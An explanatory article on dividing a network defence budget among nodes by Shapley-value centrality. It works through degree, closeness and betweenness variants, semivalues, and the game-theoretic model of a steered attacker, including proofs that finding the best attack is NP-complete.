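# Allocating network defences by Shapley-value centrality

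## Networks, centrality and the Shapley value

A network is a set of nodes and the links between them, such as computers connected by cables or people connected by friendships. Some kinds of harm spread along the links. A virus that enters one computer can reach the computers linked to it, and a person who joins an extremist group may bring in a friend. A defender rarely has enough money or staff to protect every node fully, and has to decide beforehand where the protection goes. An allocation rule is a formula for dividing a fixed defence budget among the nodes.

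*Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi, 2018) models the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender divides up to a budget Φ among the nodes, giving each node v an amount φ(v) ≥ 0. The attacker sees this allocation, chooses a first node to capture (the seed node), and then moves on to its neighbours. Nodes with more defensive resource take longer to capture. At time T, the defender discovers the attack and stops it. The attacker wants to hold as many nodes as possible by then, and the defender wants to keep that number small.

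After the seed node falls, an attack can spread at random or be steered by the attacker. A computer virus spreads at random, since its author may choose where to release it but not the route it takes from there. In a steered attack, the attacker chooses every node in the sequence. A covert organisation that recruits through friends works this way, because its recruiters can look over the acquaintances of people they have already won and pick the next candidate. Earlier work on games of this type had covered only random spread; Waniek and colleagues added an attacker who steers. The difference matters a good deal for where the defence budget should go. Heavy protection on a well-connected node slows a virus that happens to reach it, but a recruiter can see that the node is well protected and go round it if the network offers another route.

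### Scoring single nodes

Many allocation rules assume that a node's position indicates how much protection it should get. A centrality measure is a function that scores each node by its position. Alex Bavelas applied the idea to human communication in 1948, and by the late 1970s there were so many measures that Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, tried to clarify what they measured. He began with the star, a network in which one node is linked to every other node and there are no other links. Everybody agreed that the middle node of a star is as central as a node can be. Freeman pointed out that it has three distinct properties, each of which gives a measure: it has the most neighbours, it is closest to all the other nodes, and it lies on the largest number of shortest paths. In a star of five nodes, for example, the middle node lies between the two nodes in six of the ten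 pairs.

Degree counts a node's neighbours, d(v). Closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance from the others, where distance means the number of links on a shortest path. For betweenness, take every pair of other nodes, find the share of the shortest paths between them that run through v, and average these shares. In a network of n nodes the formulas are

$$c_{\text{degree}}(v)=\frac{d(v)}{n-1}, \qquad c_{\text{closeness}}(v)=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{w}\text{dist}(v,w)}$$

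$$c_{\text{betweenness}}(v)=\frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{\{s,t\}}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, σ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the last sum runs over all pairs that do not include v. All three scores equal 1 at the centre of a star. Closeness only makes sense when every node can reach every other, because an unreachable node is infinitely far away.

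Freeman read degree as a sign of how active a person can be in communication, betweenness as a sign of control over what others hear, and closeness as a sign of independence or speed. The centre of a star network ranks first on all three measures, but in other networks they can favour different nodes. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with thirteen nodes. Two nodes tie for the highest degree with five neighbours each, one of those two has the highest betweenness, and a third node has the highest closeness. A defender who wants to protect the central nodes therefore has to choose a measure, and *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues hundreds of them.

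### Groups that only work together

All three of these measures assess each node by itself, so they can miss what nodes do together. In the network of Michalak and colleagues, three nodes (v6, v7 and v8) connect the left half to the right half. Suppose a disease breaks out on the left. If doctors vaccinate only one of the people at these nodes, the disease still crosses through the other two, but vaccinating all three protects the right half.

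Conversely, nodes that look good individually can make a poor group. In *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018) treat a similar network as a map of city districts and look for sites for two hospitals. The two districts with the highest closeness are next to each other, so the second hospital would largely serve people whom the first already serves. They list four better pairs, none of which includes the district with the highest closeness.

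One remedy is to score groups directly, but a network of 100 nodes has more than 10³⁰ groups. A defender must also allocate the budget to individual nodes, and even a complete list of group scores would not determine what to do with a node that belongs to some good groups and some bad ones. Cooperative game theory provides a way to convert the scores of groups into scores for their members.

In that theory a coalition is any set of players, here any set of nodes. A characteristic function u gives every coalition a number, its worth, and the empty coalition is worth zero. Lloyd Shapley's proposal of 1953, now the Shapley value, divides the worth of the whole among the players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The usual picture is of players who arrive at a meeting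 point one by one, in random order. Each receives whatever their arrival adds to the worth of those already there, and the Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

$$\psi(v,u)=\sum_{C\subseteq V\setminus\{v\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(u(C\cup\{v\})-u(C)\bigr)$$

V is the set of all n nodes, and the sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out v. The large bracket is what v adds to C. The fraction is the probability that the members of C, and nobody else, arrive before v. Those members can arrive in |C|! orders, the nodes after v in (n − |C| − 1)! orders, and all n nodes in n! orders.

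The Shapley value gives a sensible answer in the vaccination example. Let a coalition be worth 1 if it contains v6, v7 and v8, and 0 otherwise. A node then adds value only when it is the last of these three to arrive. Each of the three arrives last in a third of all orders, so each scores 1/3 and every other node scores 0.

Shapley also proved that his value is the only way of dividing the worth that meets all of four conditions. The scores must add up to the worth of the full set; players in identical roles must score the same; a player who never adds anything must score zero; and if two games are added together, each player's scores must add too. These are conditions for dividing a gain fairly among the people who produced it. They don't address attacks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a budget split in proportion to Shapley values will protect a network well.

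### The path a–b–c

The calculation is short enough to do by hand on a path of three nodes, a, b and c, with b in the middle. Let a coalition be worth the number of nodes that are in it or adjacent to it. Then {a} is worth 2, because it covers a and b, and {c} is worth 2 for the same reason. The coalition {b} is worth 3, as is every coalition of two or more nodes. The three nodes can arrive in six orders.

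| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 5/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

The middle node, b, has a Shapley value of 4/3 and each end node has 5/6, and the three values add up to 3, the worth of the whole path. Node b has twice the degree of an end node but only 1.6 times the Shapley value, because when b joins late, most of what it could have added is already there.

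This version of the Shapley value has the name Shapley degree. Listing orders stops being practical almost at once (ten nodes have 3,628,800 of them), but Michalak and colleagues found a formula that gives the same scores directly from the degrees of a node and its neighbours. Waniek and colleagues use two further versions, which differ only in the characteristic function:

- In Shapley closeness, a coalition is worth the number of nodes within a set distance of it, its own members included. They set the distance at three links.
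- In Shapley betweenness, a coalition is worth the share of shortest paths between outside nodes that pass through it, added up over all pairs of outside nodes.

On the path a–b–c, Shapley closeness gives every node a score of 1, because all three are within three links of one another and whichever joins the coalition first brings in all three. Shapley betweenness gives b a score of 1/3 and each end −1/6. The ends have negative scores because either one lowers the coalition's worth when it joins b. The coalition {b} is worth 1, since b lies on the only path between a and c, but once either end joins, there is no longer a pair of outside nodes to lie between, and the worth drops to zero.

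The vaccination story only partly supports these three measures, though the literature tends to use it to recommend them. Under all three characteristic functions, merging two coalitions never increases their total value. Any node that the merged coalition reaches was already within reach of one of its parts, and any shortest path that it interrupts already ran through one of them. The Shapley measures therefore correct for overlap, as with the two hospitals, but give no bonus to nodes like v6, v7 and v8 for achieving together what none achieves alone. "Synergy", the word that Waniek and colleagues use for what these scores express, slightly overstates it. A defender who cares about such groups would need a different characteristic function, like the all-or-nothing one above.

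### From scores to budgets

A score becomes a budget in one of two ways. A High rule gives each node a share in proportion to its score c(v), and a Low rule gives it a share in proportion to the inverse of that score:

$$\phi_{\text{High}}(v)=\frac{c(v)}{\sum_{w}c(w)}\,\Phi, \qquad \phi_{\text{Low}}(v)=\frac{1/c(v)}{\sum_{w}1/c(w)}\,\Phi$$

High rules protect hubs, which matter because they can pass things on to many neighbours. Low rules are less intuitive. Waniek and colleagues motivate one of them, Low degree, by observing that some criminal groups tend to recruit lonely and isolated people, who have few links. Low rules are also worth considering more generally, because an attacker who steers will look for weak spots, which a High rule leaves at the edge of the network.

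Two other rules need no centrality score. The Uniform rule gives every node the same amount, Φ/n. The Equality rule tries to make as many nodes as possible equally hard to capture first. In the model of Waniek and colleagues, the time an attacker needs for the seed node is its degree plus the resource on it, so a node with few links starts out as an easy target. The Equality rule tops up the easiest nodes until the budget runs out:

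$$\phi_{\text{Equality}}(v)=\max\bigl(0,\; s^{*}-d(v)\bigr)$$

where s* is the highest common level that the defender can afford. A node whose degree is already above that level gets nothing. The idea goes back to work by Bachrach, Draief and Goyal on two targets with random contagion between them, where the best defence gives both targets the same level of security. Note that the rule evens out only the first capture. Later captures get quicker as more of a node's neighbours fall, and the rule makes no allowance for that.

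With a budget of 18 units, the path a–b–c comes out as follows.

| Rule | Each end node | Middle node |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 6 |
| Equality | 6.33 | 5.33 |
| High degree | 4.5 | 9 |
| Low degree | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| High Shapley degree | 5 | 8 |
| Low Shapley degree | 6.86 | 4.29 |

Both Shapley rules are closer to the Uniform rule than the corresponding degree rules are, because the three nodes differ less in Shapley score than in degree. The Equality rule gives the end nodes slightly more than the middle node, and with a budget of less than 2 units it would give the middle node nothing.

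The two formulas fail for some scores. Low betweenness is undefined at the end nodes of the path, because their betweenness is zero and has no inverse. The High formula divides by the sum of the scores, which is always zero for Shapley betweenness because the coalition of all nodes leaves no outside pairs and is therefore worth nothing. Anyone using these rules must first adjust the scores, for instance by adding a constant to each, and the size of the constant affects how the budget is divided.

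### Moving first

Because the defender moves first and the attacker can see the move, this is a Stackelberg game. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a leader commits to an action, a follower observes it and gives the best response, and the leader must choose with that response in mind. In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's move, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing course alone. Airport security is a typical Stackelberg game because anyone planning an attack can watch the patrols beforehand. ARMOR, one of the best-known systems built on such games, helped to protect Los Angeles International Airport.

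Stackelberg games are solved by working backwards. For each division of the budget, the defender finds the attack that captures the most nodes, then chooses the division for which that number is smallest. In general, ties matter to the leader, here the defender, because a follower with two equally good responses might pick the one that hurts the leader more. They don't matter in this game because the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, so the defender loses the same amount whichever of the tied attacks the attacker picks.

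Working backwards is simple to describe but very hard to carry out on a large network, especially when the attacker directs the attack. This difficulty is the practical argument for allocation rules, which are quick to compute and may come close enough to the best defence.

Mathematical analysis can show what a score rewards on any network, but not how many nodes an attacker will capture. Exact solutions and equilibrium analysis can identify the best defence, but only for simple networks or under strong assumptions. Simulations can handle large and irregular networks, but they compare only the defences and attacks programmed into them. Coverage and removal tests have no attacker who responds to a budget. For example, *Sphere of Influence Centrality via Shapley Values* (Dharmawan, Limanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a network a chosen set of nodes can reach, which is evidence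 about the scores and only indirectly about defence.

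## Mathematical analysis: what the Shapley-based measures reward

The Shapley degree is based on a game in which a coalition covers its members and their neighbours. Suri and Narahari used this game in 2008 to look for influential people in social networks, and estimated the scores by sampling random orders. In 2010 Aadithya, Ravindran and colleagues gave an exact formula in *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Centrality in Networks*, and Michalak and colleagues later wrote out the proof.

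### Credit for the first to arrive

A node w is covered as soon as w or any of its d(w) neighbours arrives, and later arrivals cannot add it again. So in every order, only the first of these 1 + d(w) nodes to arrive gets the credit for covering w. In a random order each of them is equally likely to arrive first, so each gets the credit with probability 1/(1 + d(w)).

A node v can earn credit only for itself and for its neighbours. Adding up the probabilities gives its score:

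$$\psi_{\text{degree}}(v)=\frac{1}{1+d(v)}+\sum_{w\in N(v)}\frac{1}{1+d(w)}$$

Here N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. On the path a–b–c, node a gets 1/2 for itself and 1/3 for b, for a total of 5/6. Node b gets 1/3 for itself and 1/2 for each end, for a total of 4/3. Listing all six orders gave the same values. A computer only has to visit each node and each link, so the formula is practical for very large networks. On the power grid of the western United States, Michalak and colleagues computed exact scores about 1,600 times faster than random sampling could produce scores with a 10 per cent error.

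A neighbour with no other links adds 1/2 to a node's score, while a neighbour with nine links adds only 1/10. A node therefore scores highly by having many neighbours with few links of their own. Michalak and colleagues put it as "power comes from being connected to those who are powerless". In their thirteen-node network, v1 and v2 tie for the highest degree, but v1 has the higher Shapley degree because two of its neighbours have no other link, while all of v2's neighbours have other links. The idea of sharing credit in this way is older than the formula. Tarkowski, Szczepański and colleagues (2018) recount in *Efficient Computation of Semivalues for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* that van den Brink and Gilles proposed it in 2000, with each of k nodes that dominate another node getting 1/k of the reward for it.

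Gaining a link can lower a node's score. Suppose a node with a single link gains a second one, to a hub that already has d links. The credit the node gets for itself falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and it gains 1/(d + 2) from the hub, so its score falls if d is greater than 4. A High rule then takes resource away from the node, even though an attacker now has a second way to reach it.

### Distance, thresholds and shortest paths

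The argument also works if a coalition covers everything within δ links of it, which is the game behind Shapley closeness. Let B(w) be the set of nodes within δ links of w, with w included. The credit for w goes to the first member of B(w) to arrive, so

$$\psi_{\text{closeness}}(v)=\sum_{w\in B(v)}\frac{1}{|B(w)|}$$

Finding the distances takes most of the computing time. Michalak and colleagues can also replace the sharp cut-off with a worth that declines gradually with distance, which takes about as long to compute.

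Another version counts a node as covered only if it is in the coalition or has at least k neighbours there. This suits cases where one contact isn't enough, such as a teenager who tries drugs only after several friends have done so. It could also suit a defender who regards a node as safe once k of its neighbours have protection. To find the score, line up w and its neighbours in order of arrival. If w is among the first k in the line, it covers itself, and this has probability k/(1 + d(w)). Otherwise the credit goes to the kth neighbour to arrive, and each neighbour is equally likely to be that one. The score is

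$$\psi_{k}(v)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{k}{1+d(v)}\right)+\sum_{w\in N(v)}\max\!\left(0,\frac{1+d(w)-k}{d(w)\,(1+d(w))}\right)$$

The minimum and maximum are there for nodes with fewer than k neighbours, which nobody but themselves can cover.

Setting k = 2 reverses the ranking on the path a–b–c, giving each end node 7/6 and the middle node 2/3. The two ends together cover b, but b can't help cover either of them because each has only one neighbour. A High rule would now protect the ends most. Unlike the ordinary cover game, this game also has a joint effect, since a and c are worth 1 each alone and 3 together.

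Shapley betweenness takes more work because a node can lower a coalition's worth by joining it. Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, followed one shortest path at a time. Say the path has ℓ nodes, including both ends. A node inside the path adds it to the coalition's total only by arriving before the other ℓ − 1 nodes, which has probability 1/ℓ. A node at one end removes the path from the total if some inner node has already arrived and the far end has not. The far end arrives earlier with probability 1/2, and the node arrives before everyone else on the path with probability 1/ℓ. That leaves a probability of 1/2 − 1/ℓ for the loss. Adding up gains and losses,

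$$\psi_{\text{betweenness}}(v)=\sum_{\{s,t\}}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}\,\ell(s,t)}-\sum_{s\neq v}\left(\frac12-\frac{1}{\ell(s,v)}\right)$$

where ℓ(s,t) is the distance from s to t plus one, and the first sum runs over pairs that do not include v. That sum is ordinary betweenness with less credit for long paths. The other sum is a penalty for being far from other nodes. In one of Szczepański's examples, two nodes have the same ordinary betweenness, 98, but Shapley scores of 18.2 and 16.1, because the lower-scoring node shares many of its paths with a third node.

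In the table, n is the number of nodes and m the number of links. The times show how the amount of computation grows with the size of the network. The running time of Szczepański's algorithm for Shapley betweenness grows at the same rate as that of the best-known algorithm for ordinary betweenness.

| Measure | What a coalition is worth | Computing time | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley degree | Nodes in it or adjacent to it | n + m | n |
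| Version with k neighbours | Nodes in it or with k neighbours in it | n + m | n |
| Shapley closeness | Nodes within δ links of it | nm + n² log n | n |
| Shapley betweenness | Share of outside shortest paths through it | nm | 0 |

Summing the scores is a useful check on the formulas. In the first three games, each node w contributes exactly one unit of credit, whichever node receives it, so the scores must add up to n. On the path, 5/6 + 4/3 + 5/6 = 3 for the Shapley degree and 7/6 + 2/3 + 7/6 = 3 for the version with k = 2. In the betweenness game, the scores sum to zero because the gains of the inner nodes on each path cancel the losses of its two ends.

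### Why the scores come out flat

If n scores add up to n, their average is 1 in any network. When all nodes have the same degree d, each node's Shapley degree is a sum of 1 + d terms that each equal 1/(1 + d), so every node scores 1. The High and Low rules then both become the Uniform rule.

Ordinary degree gives the same result in that case. The two measures differ when well-connected nodes link mainly to one another. For example, a network might have two separate pieces, one of ten nodes and one of three, with each node linked to all the others in its piece. Nodes have degree 9 in the larger piece and 2 in the smaller, so a High degree rule gives a node in the larger piece 4.5 times as much resource as one in the smaller. Every node has a Shapley degree of 1, so the High Shapley degree rule divides the budget equally.

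The Shapley degree is sometimes less flat than the degree. In a network where two hubs both link to the same eight nodes and there are no other links, a hub has four times the degree of an outer node but five times the Shapley degree (2.78 against 0.56). Which score is flatter depends on whether nodes tend to link to others of similar degree.

Shapley closeness scores are often much more even across nodes, because Waniek and colleagues set δ at three links. If everyone has ten friends, a person can have up to 910 people within three links, which in a network of a few hundred nodes may mean nearly everybody. If every node has at least 90 per cent of the network within δ, each node's score is a sum of between 0.9n and n terms, each between 1/n and 1/(0.9n), so it lies between 0.9 and 1.11. The High and Low rules are then both within about 11 per cent of equal division at every node, although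 one is supposed to be the reverse of the other. If the two perform alike in a simulation, this is probably why.

A defender who wants closeness scores that differ more between nodes can use the gradual version. On the path a–b–c, if each node has a worth of 1/(1 + distance), b scores 1.06 and each end scores 0.97. With the cut-off at three links, all three nodes score 1.

Shapley betweenness also produces a flat allocation when its scores are turned into a budget. The scores add up to zero, and Szczepański suggests rescaling them by dividing each by twice the largest ordinary betweenness in the network (as a plain sum over pairs) and adding 1/2. The results lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2. A shortest path with an inner node has at least three nodes, so a node's Shapley betweenness is never more than a third of its ordinary betweenness, and its rescaled score is never more than 2/3. A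 High rule based on these scores therefore can't give any node more than a third above its equal share.

Allocating defences by a flat score may still protect a network well, but that result would support equal division at least as much as the Shapley value.

### How large an attack?

In a random order, a node is equally likely to arrive in any position, so the coalition it joins is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley value weights coalition sizes this way whatever the characteristic function is.

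Szczepański argues that Shapley betweenness suits a defender who doesn't know the size of the attack. Spyware has infected some of the computers in a network, and it can monitor more traffic when more shortest paths run through the infected set. The administrators don't know which computers are infected or how many, and they have to choose one to examine first. They should choose the computer whose removal from the infected set would, on average, lower that set's worth the most. If exactly one computer is infected, ordinary betweenness gives the answer. If every size of infection from 1 to n, the number of computers in the network, is equally likely, and all sets of the same size are equally likely, Shapley betweenness gives the exact answer.

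Szczepański himself doubts the assumption about sizes. In his other example, a banking crisis, he points out that one bank failing and all of them failing are hardly equally likely. Not knowing the size of an attack is a reason to plan for a range of sizes, but it's rarely a reason to think that losing the entire network is as likely as losing one node.

Semivalues relax the assumption by letting the user choose a probability β(k) for each coalition size k. A semivalue is still a weighted average of what a node adds to coalitions, and the Shapley value is the case where β(k) = 1/n for every size. The Banzhaf index, another well-known semivalue, makes every coalition equally likely, so most of its weight falls on sizes near half the network. Tarkowski and colleagues describe the two extremes in their review. If all the weight is on the empty coalition, a semivalue measures what a node achieves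 alone, which is its ordinary centrality. If all the weight is on size n − 1, it measures how much the full set loses when the node leaves. In the cover game that loss is zero for any node with a neighbour, because the other nodes already cover everything.

How much the choice matters is easy to work out for the cover game. At coalition size k, node v gets the credit for a neighbour w if the coalition contains neither w nor any of w's other neighbours. The probability is

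$$\binom{n-1-d(w)}{k}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k}$$

In a network of 101 nodes, the credit for two kinds of neighbour comes out as follows.

| Weight on coalition sizes | Neighbour with 1 link | Neighbour with 10 links | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on size 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All on size 10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Equal on all sizes (Shapley) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| All on size 50 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 840 |

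So a defender who expects to lose about ten nodes should prefer scores closer to ordinary degree than the Shapley degree is. If coalitions stand for sets of protected nodes, the same applies to a defender whose budget will fully protect about ten nodes. Giving more weight to coalitions near a known size uses information that the Shapley value leaves out.

Using another semivalue in place of the Shapley value has only modest drawbacks. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that always divides up exactly the worth of the full set, but a High rule rescales the scores to fit the budget anyway. Computing time isn't a serious obstacle either. Tarkowski, Szczepański and their co-authors proved that semivalues can be computed in polynomial time for a broad family of degree, closeness and betweenness games, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For betweenness,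 Szczepański's algorithm for semivalues takes about n times as long as his algorithm for the Shapley value.

A harder problem is that every semivalue treats all coalitions of the same size as equally likely, whereas an attack that spreads from neighbour to neighbour always captures a connected set of nodes. A ring of 100 nodes has about 17 trillion sets of ten nodes, and only 100 of them are connected. No choice of β can make those 100 more likely than the other sets of ten. Some games make a coalition's worth depend on whether its members are connected, but Szczepański proved that computing the Shapley value in such games is #P-hard, so exact scores are impractical for large networks.

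### Scores based on the spread of influence

*Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality* (Chen and Teng, 2016) instead builds the spreading process into the characteristic function. In the model Chen and Teng use for their experiments, each newly active node gets one chance to activate each neighbour, and each link has its own probability of success. The worth of a coalition is the average number of nodes that end up active if its members start the process. Chen and Teng call the Shapley value of this game Shapley centrality and compare it with single-node influence, the average number of nodes that end up active when one node starts alone.

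They proved that Shapley centrality is the only measure that meets five conditions:

- Renaming the nodes changes nothing.
- The scores add up to n.
- If two nodes can't influence anybody, removing one leaves the other's score unchanged.
- If chance decides which of several spreading processes will occur, a node's score is the average of its scores in each.
- If r nodes must all be active before they can activate one further node, that node scores r/(r + 1).

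Chen and Teng justify the last condition, the least obvious of the five, by imagining the r nodes and the remaining node bargaining over the credit for the remaining node's activation. For r = 2, the remaining node scores 2/3 and the other two score 7/6 each, exactly as on the path a–b–c with k = 2, where a and c cover b only if both join. Single-node influence gives all three nodes a score of 1, since none can activate another alone. Like Shapley's own conditions, these five concern how credit is divided, not defence.

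The algorithm neatly extends the degree formula. It picks a node w at random and traces one random run of the process backwards to find the set R of all nodes that would have activated w, including w itself. Each member of R is equally likely to arrive first and take the credit, so each gets 1/|R|. The algorithm averages these credits over many runs and multiplies by n. If R is always w and its neighbours, the result is the Shapley degree. If each member of R gets 1 instead of 1/|R|, the same algorithm estimates single-node influence. The two measures therefore differ only in the division by |R|, which lowers a node's credit when many other nodes could also have activated w.

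Chen and Teng tested the program on a network of 4.8 million bloggers with 69 million links, where computing Shapley centrality took about 2.3 hours and single-node influence took four and a half minutes. On one version of a network of academic co-authors, Shapley centrality took nearly seven days and single-node influence took 28 seconds. Many of these academics could each reach the same large part of the network, so their Shapley scores were low and the program needed far more runs to estimate them. The two rankings also had little in common on this network, and the academic with the highest Shapley centrality ranked around 68,000th by single-node influence.

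If each link works equally well in both directions, every node has a Shapley centrality of 1. In any one run, the links that work divide the network into connected pieces. A node in a piece of size s can activate s nodes, and it shares the credit for each of them with s − 1 others, so its score is s × 1/s = 1. This holds for any network shape, so a High rule becomes the Uniform rule even on a star.

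Chen and Teng reply that equal influence in both directions is unrealistic, and that we consider the centre of a star important partly because we assume it influences the others more than they influence it. That seems fair for people, but less convincing for a virus moving between similar computers.

### Reach and losses averted

The main objection to all these scores is that their characteristic functions measure how far a coalition reaches, whereas a defender wants to know how many nodes protection would save. For example, if a virus starts at an outer computer in a five-computer star and crosses every link it meets, all five computers are lost without protection. Fully protecting the centre saves four of them and fully protecting another outer computer saves only that one, yet all five have a Shapley centrality of 1.

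The best reply starts from Szczepański's spyware problem. When the defender clears a node from an infected set, the set's reach falls by the amount that node added to it. The Shapley value averages this amount, so in that sense it does measure losses averted.

For any measure of reach u, the reach lost when a coalition C drops out of the full set V is u(V) − u(V \ C). As a characteristic function, this loss has the same Shapley values as u. In the cover game, it counts the nodes that are in C together with all their neighbours. *The CriticalSet problem* (2026) studies a game of this kind, in which contributors support items and a coalition is worth the number of items whose contributors all belong to it. The last contributor to arrive gets the credit for an item. Each member of a group is as likely to arrive last as first, so w and its neighbours again get 1/(1 + d(w)) each. The Shapley degree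 is therefore the same whether counting w requires only one member of this group or all of them, which partly answers the complaint that the measure ignores what nodes can only do together.

The reply works for spyware that stays where it is, or for harm that travels one link, but not for an attack that keeps spreading. A node removed from the set where the attack starts can still catch the virus and pass it on. In the star, removing the centre from the starting set saves no nodes if an outer node is still in it. Aadithya and colleagues motivate their work partly with cascading failures, but in the cover game they begin with, the spread stops after one link.

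The Shapley degree also suits the model of Waniek and colleagues. The time to capture a node in that model is its degree plus its resource, divided, for every node after the seed node, by the number of its captured neighbours. If every node has one unit of resource, the attacker can capture v first in 1 + d(v) units of time, and then any neighbour w in 1 + d(w). If speed is one divided by time, v's Shapley degree is exactly the sum of the speeds for v and each of its neighbours. A High rule therefore puts most resource on nodes that the attacker can capture quickly or whose neighbours it can then capture quickly. This match looks like a coincidence, since Suri and Narahari had influence in mind, and it covers only the first two captures. It also weakens as the budget grows, because differences in degree matter less when every node has a large amount of resource.

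None of these scores depends on the time limit, but the best allocation does. In the earlier example of a budget of 18 on the path a–b–c, the High Shapley degree rule allocates 5, 8 and 5, and the Uniform rule allocates 6 to each node. To take one node, an attacker needs 6 units of time under the High rule and 7 under the Uniform rule. To take two nodes, the attacker needs 16 and 15 units respectively. The Uniform rule therefore saves one more node than the High rule if the defender stops the attack at time 6.5, but one fewer if the defender stops it at time 15.5.

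Tarkowski, Szczepański and their co-authors note that there is no wide agreement on which of these measures suits which purpose. For defence, the natural characteristic function would be the number of nodes saved by protecting a coalition. But finding the worth of even one coalition would require working out the attacker's best response to it. Waniek and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete when the attacker steers the spread, so no known method solves it quickly on every large network. Reach is a substitute that is feasible to compute.

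## Exact solutions: the best defence on simple networks

All the centrality scores are substitutes for the division of the budget that loses the fewest nodes to the best possible attack, which usually can't be found. Waniek and colleagues found this division exactly for a few simple networks. Their results give a standard for judging the allocation rules, at least on those networks.

### The security diffusion game

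Waniek and colleagues call their model a security diffusion game. Once the defender has divided the budget, the attacker chooses a sequence of nodes and attacks them in order. The first node, called the seed node, can be any node, but every later node must have a neighbour that the attacker already holds. The attacker's payoff is the number of nodes captured by time T, and the defender's is minus that number.

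The time needed to capture a node v is

$$\tau(v)=\frac{d(v)+\phi(v)}{q(v)}$$

where q(v) is the number of v's neighbours that the attacker already holds, or 1 for the seed node. Take a person with ten friends and no protection. If one friend has joined an extremist group, recruiting this person takes ten units of time, and if five have joined it takes two. Ten units of resource would double both times. In this formula, a unit of resource has the same effect as one more friend whom the group can never recruit.

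The division by captured neighbours comes from economics. *Optimal diversification strategies in the networks of related products* (Alshamsi, Pinheiro and Hidalgo, 2017) found that a country's chance of starting to export a product rises almost in proportion to the share of related products it already exports. The pattern was much the same for countries entering new research fields. If the chance of success per attempt is the share of neighbours already held, the expected number of attempts is the degree divided by the number held, which is the formula above without φ. Waniek and colleagues added the defender's resource and treated the expected time as certain. They also cite research on how behaviour spreads through social networks, but didn't fit the formula to data on recruitment or attacks.

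Their own example has nine nodes, of which the attacker captures five.

| Node | Degree | Resource | Neighbours already held | Time needed | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v8 (seed) | 3 | 1 | none | 4 | 4 |
| v6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| v3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| v4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| v7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 26 |

The last capture is quick because the attacker already holds both of v7's neighbours. If the attacker held only one, the capture would take 4 units and end at time 28.

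### Why the best attack is hard to find

An attacker has to choose between nodes that fall quickly and nodes that make later captures quicker. A wheel, which is a star whose outer nodes also form a ring, shows this trade-off. Suppose an undefended wheel has a hub and 100 rim nodes, and the attacker already holds one rim node. Capturing the next rim node takes 3 units of time, while capturing the hub takes 100. But the hub takes less time as more of the rim falls, and once the attacker holds it, most of the remaining rim nodes take only 1.5 units each.

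Alshamsi and colleagues derived a formula for the time an attacker needs to take a whole wheel network. Here it gives 248 units if the attacker goes for the hub at once. An attacker who always takes the quickest node takes the hub only after 34 rim nodes and needs about 200 units. The best plan is to take the hub after eight rim nodes, for a total of 171 units.

On a wheel, the attacker only has to decide when to take the hub. On an irregular network, there can be a choice like this at every step, and Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the best sequence from a given seed node is NP-complete. Checking how many nodes a proposed sequence captures in time is easy, but a method that quickly found the best sequence on every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

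The proof uses one of those problems, set cover. Given a collection of three-item sets, the question is whether some b of them together contain every item. With the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}, the first two cover all six items, but anyone who starts with {2,3,4} will need all three.

Waniek and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a network. The seed node has a link to one node for each set, and each set node leads, through connecting nodes, to the nodes for its three items. The set nodes and connecting nodes have a lot of resource and fall slowly. Each item node has a large cluster of undefended nodes attached, which fall in one unit each. The target number of captures is so high that the attacker needs the cluster of every item, and the time limit leaves room for only b set nodes. The attacker can therefore reach the target only if b sets cover all the items. (The proof starts the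 clock after the seed node has fallen, although the seed takes time too. Lengthening the time limit by that amount puts this right.)

Even a nearly optimal attack can be hard to find. *Computational Aspects of Optimal Strategic Network Diffusion* (Waniek, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2018) studied a version without a defender, in which the aim is to capture a given number of nodes as fast as possible and links can carry influence in one direction only. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee a capture time within a factor of about ln n of the best, which is a factor of 6.9 for 1,000 nodes.

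They also showed that always taking the quickest node can be a poor strategy for an attacker. In one of their networks, the seed node is linked to 10,000 outer nodes, each of which is linked to the same 99 hubs. Capturing everything takes more than 51,800 units if the attacker always takes the quickest node, but 29,800 if it takes 100 outer nodes, then all the hubs, then the rest. These are worst cases, and the quick-capture attack may do well on ordinary networks. Still, a defender who tests an allocation only against simple attacks may underestimate the losses.

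### Is the defender's problem hard too?

To compare two allocations, a defender needs to know the best attack on each, which nobody can compute reliably on a large network. Waniek and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of finding the best attack may make it prohibitively hard for the defender to choose a good allocation.

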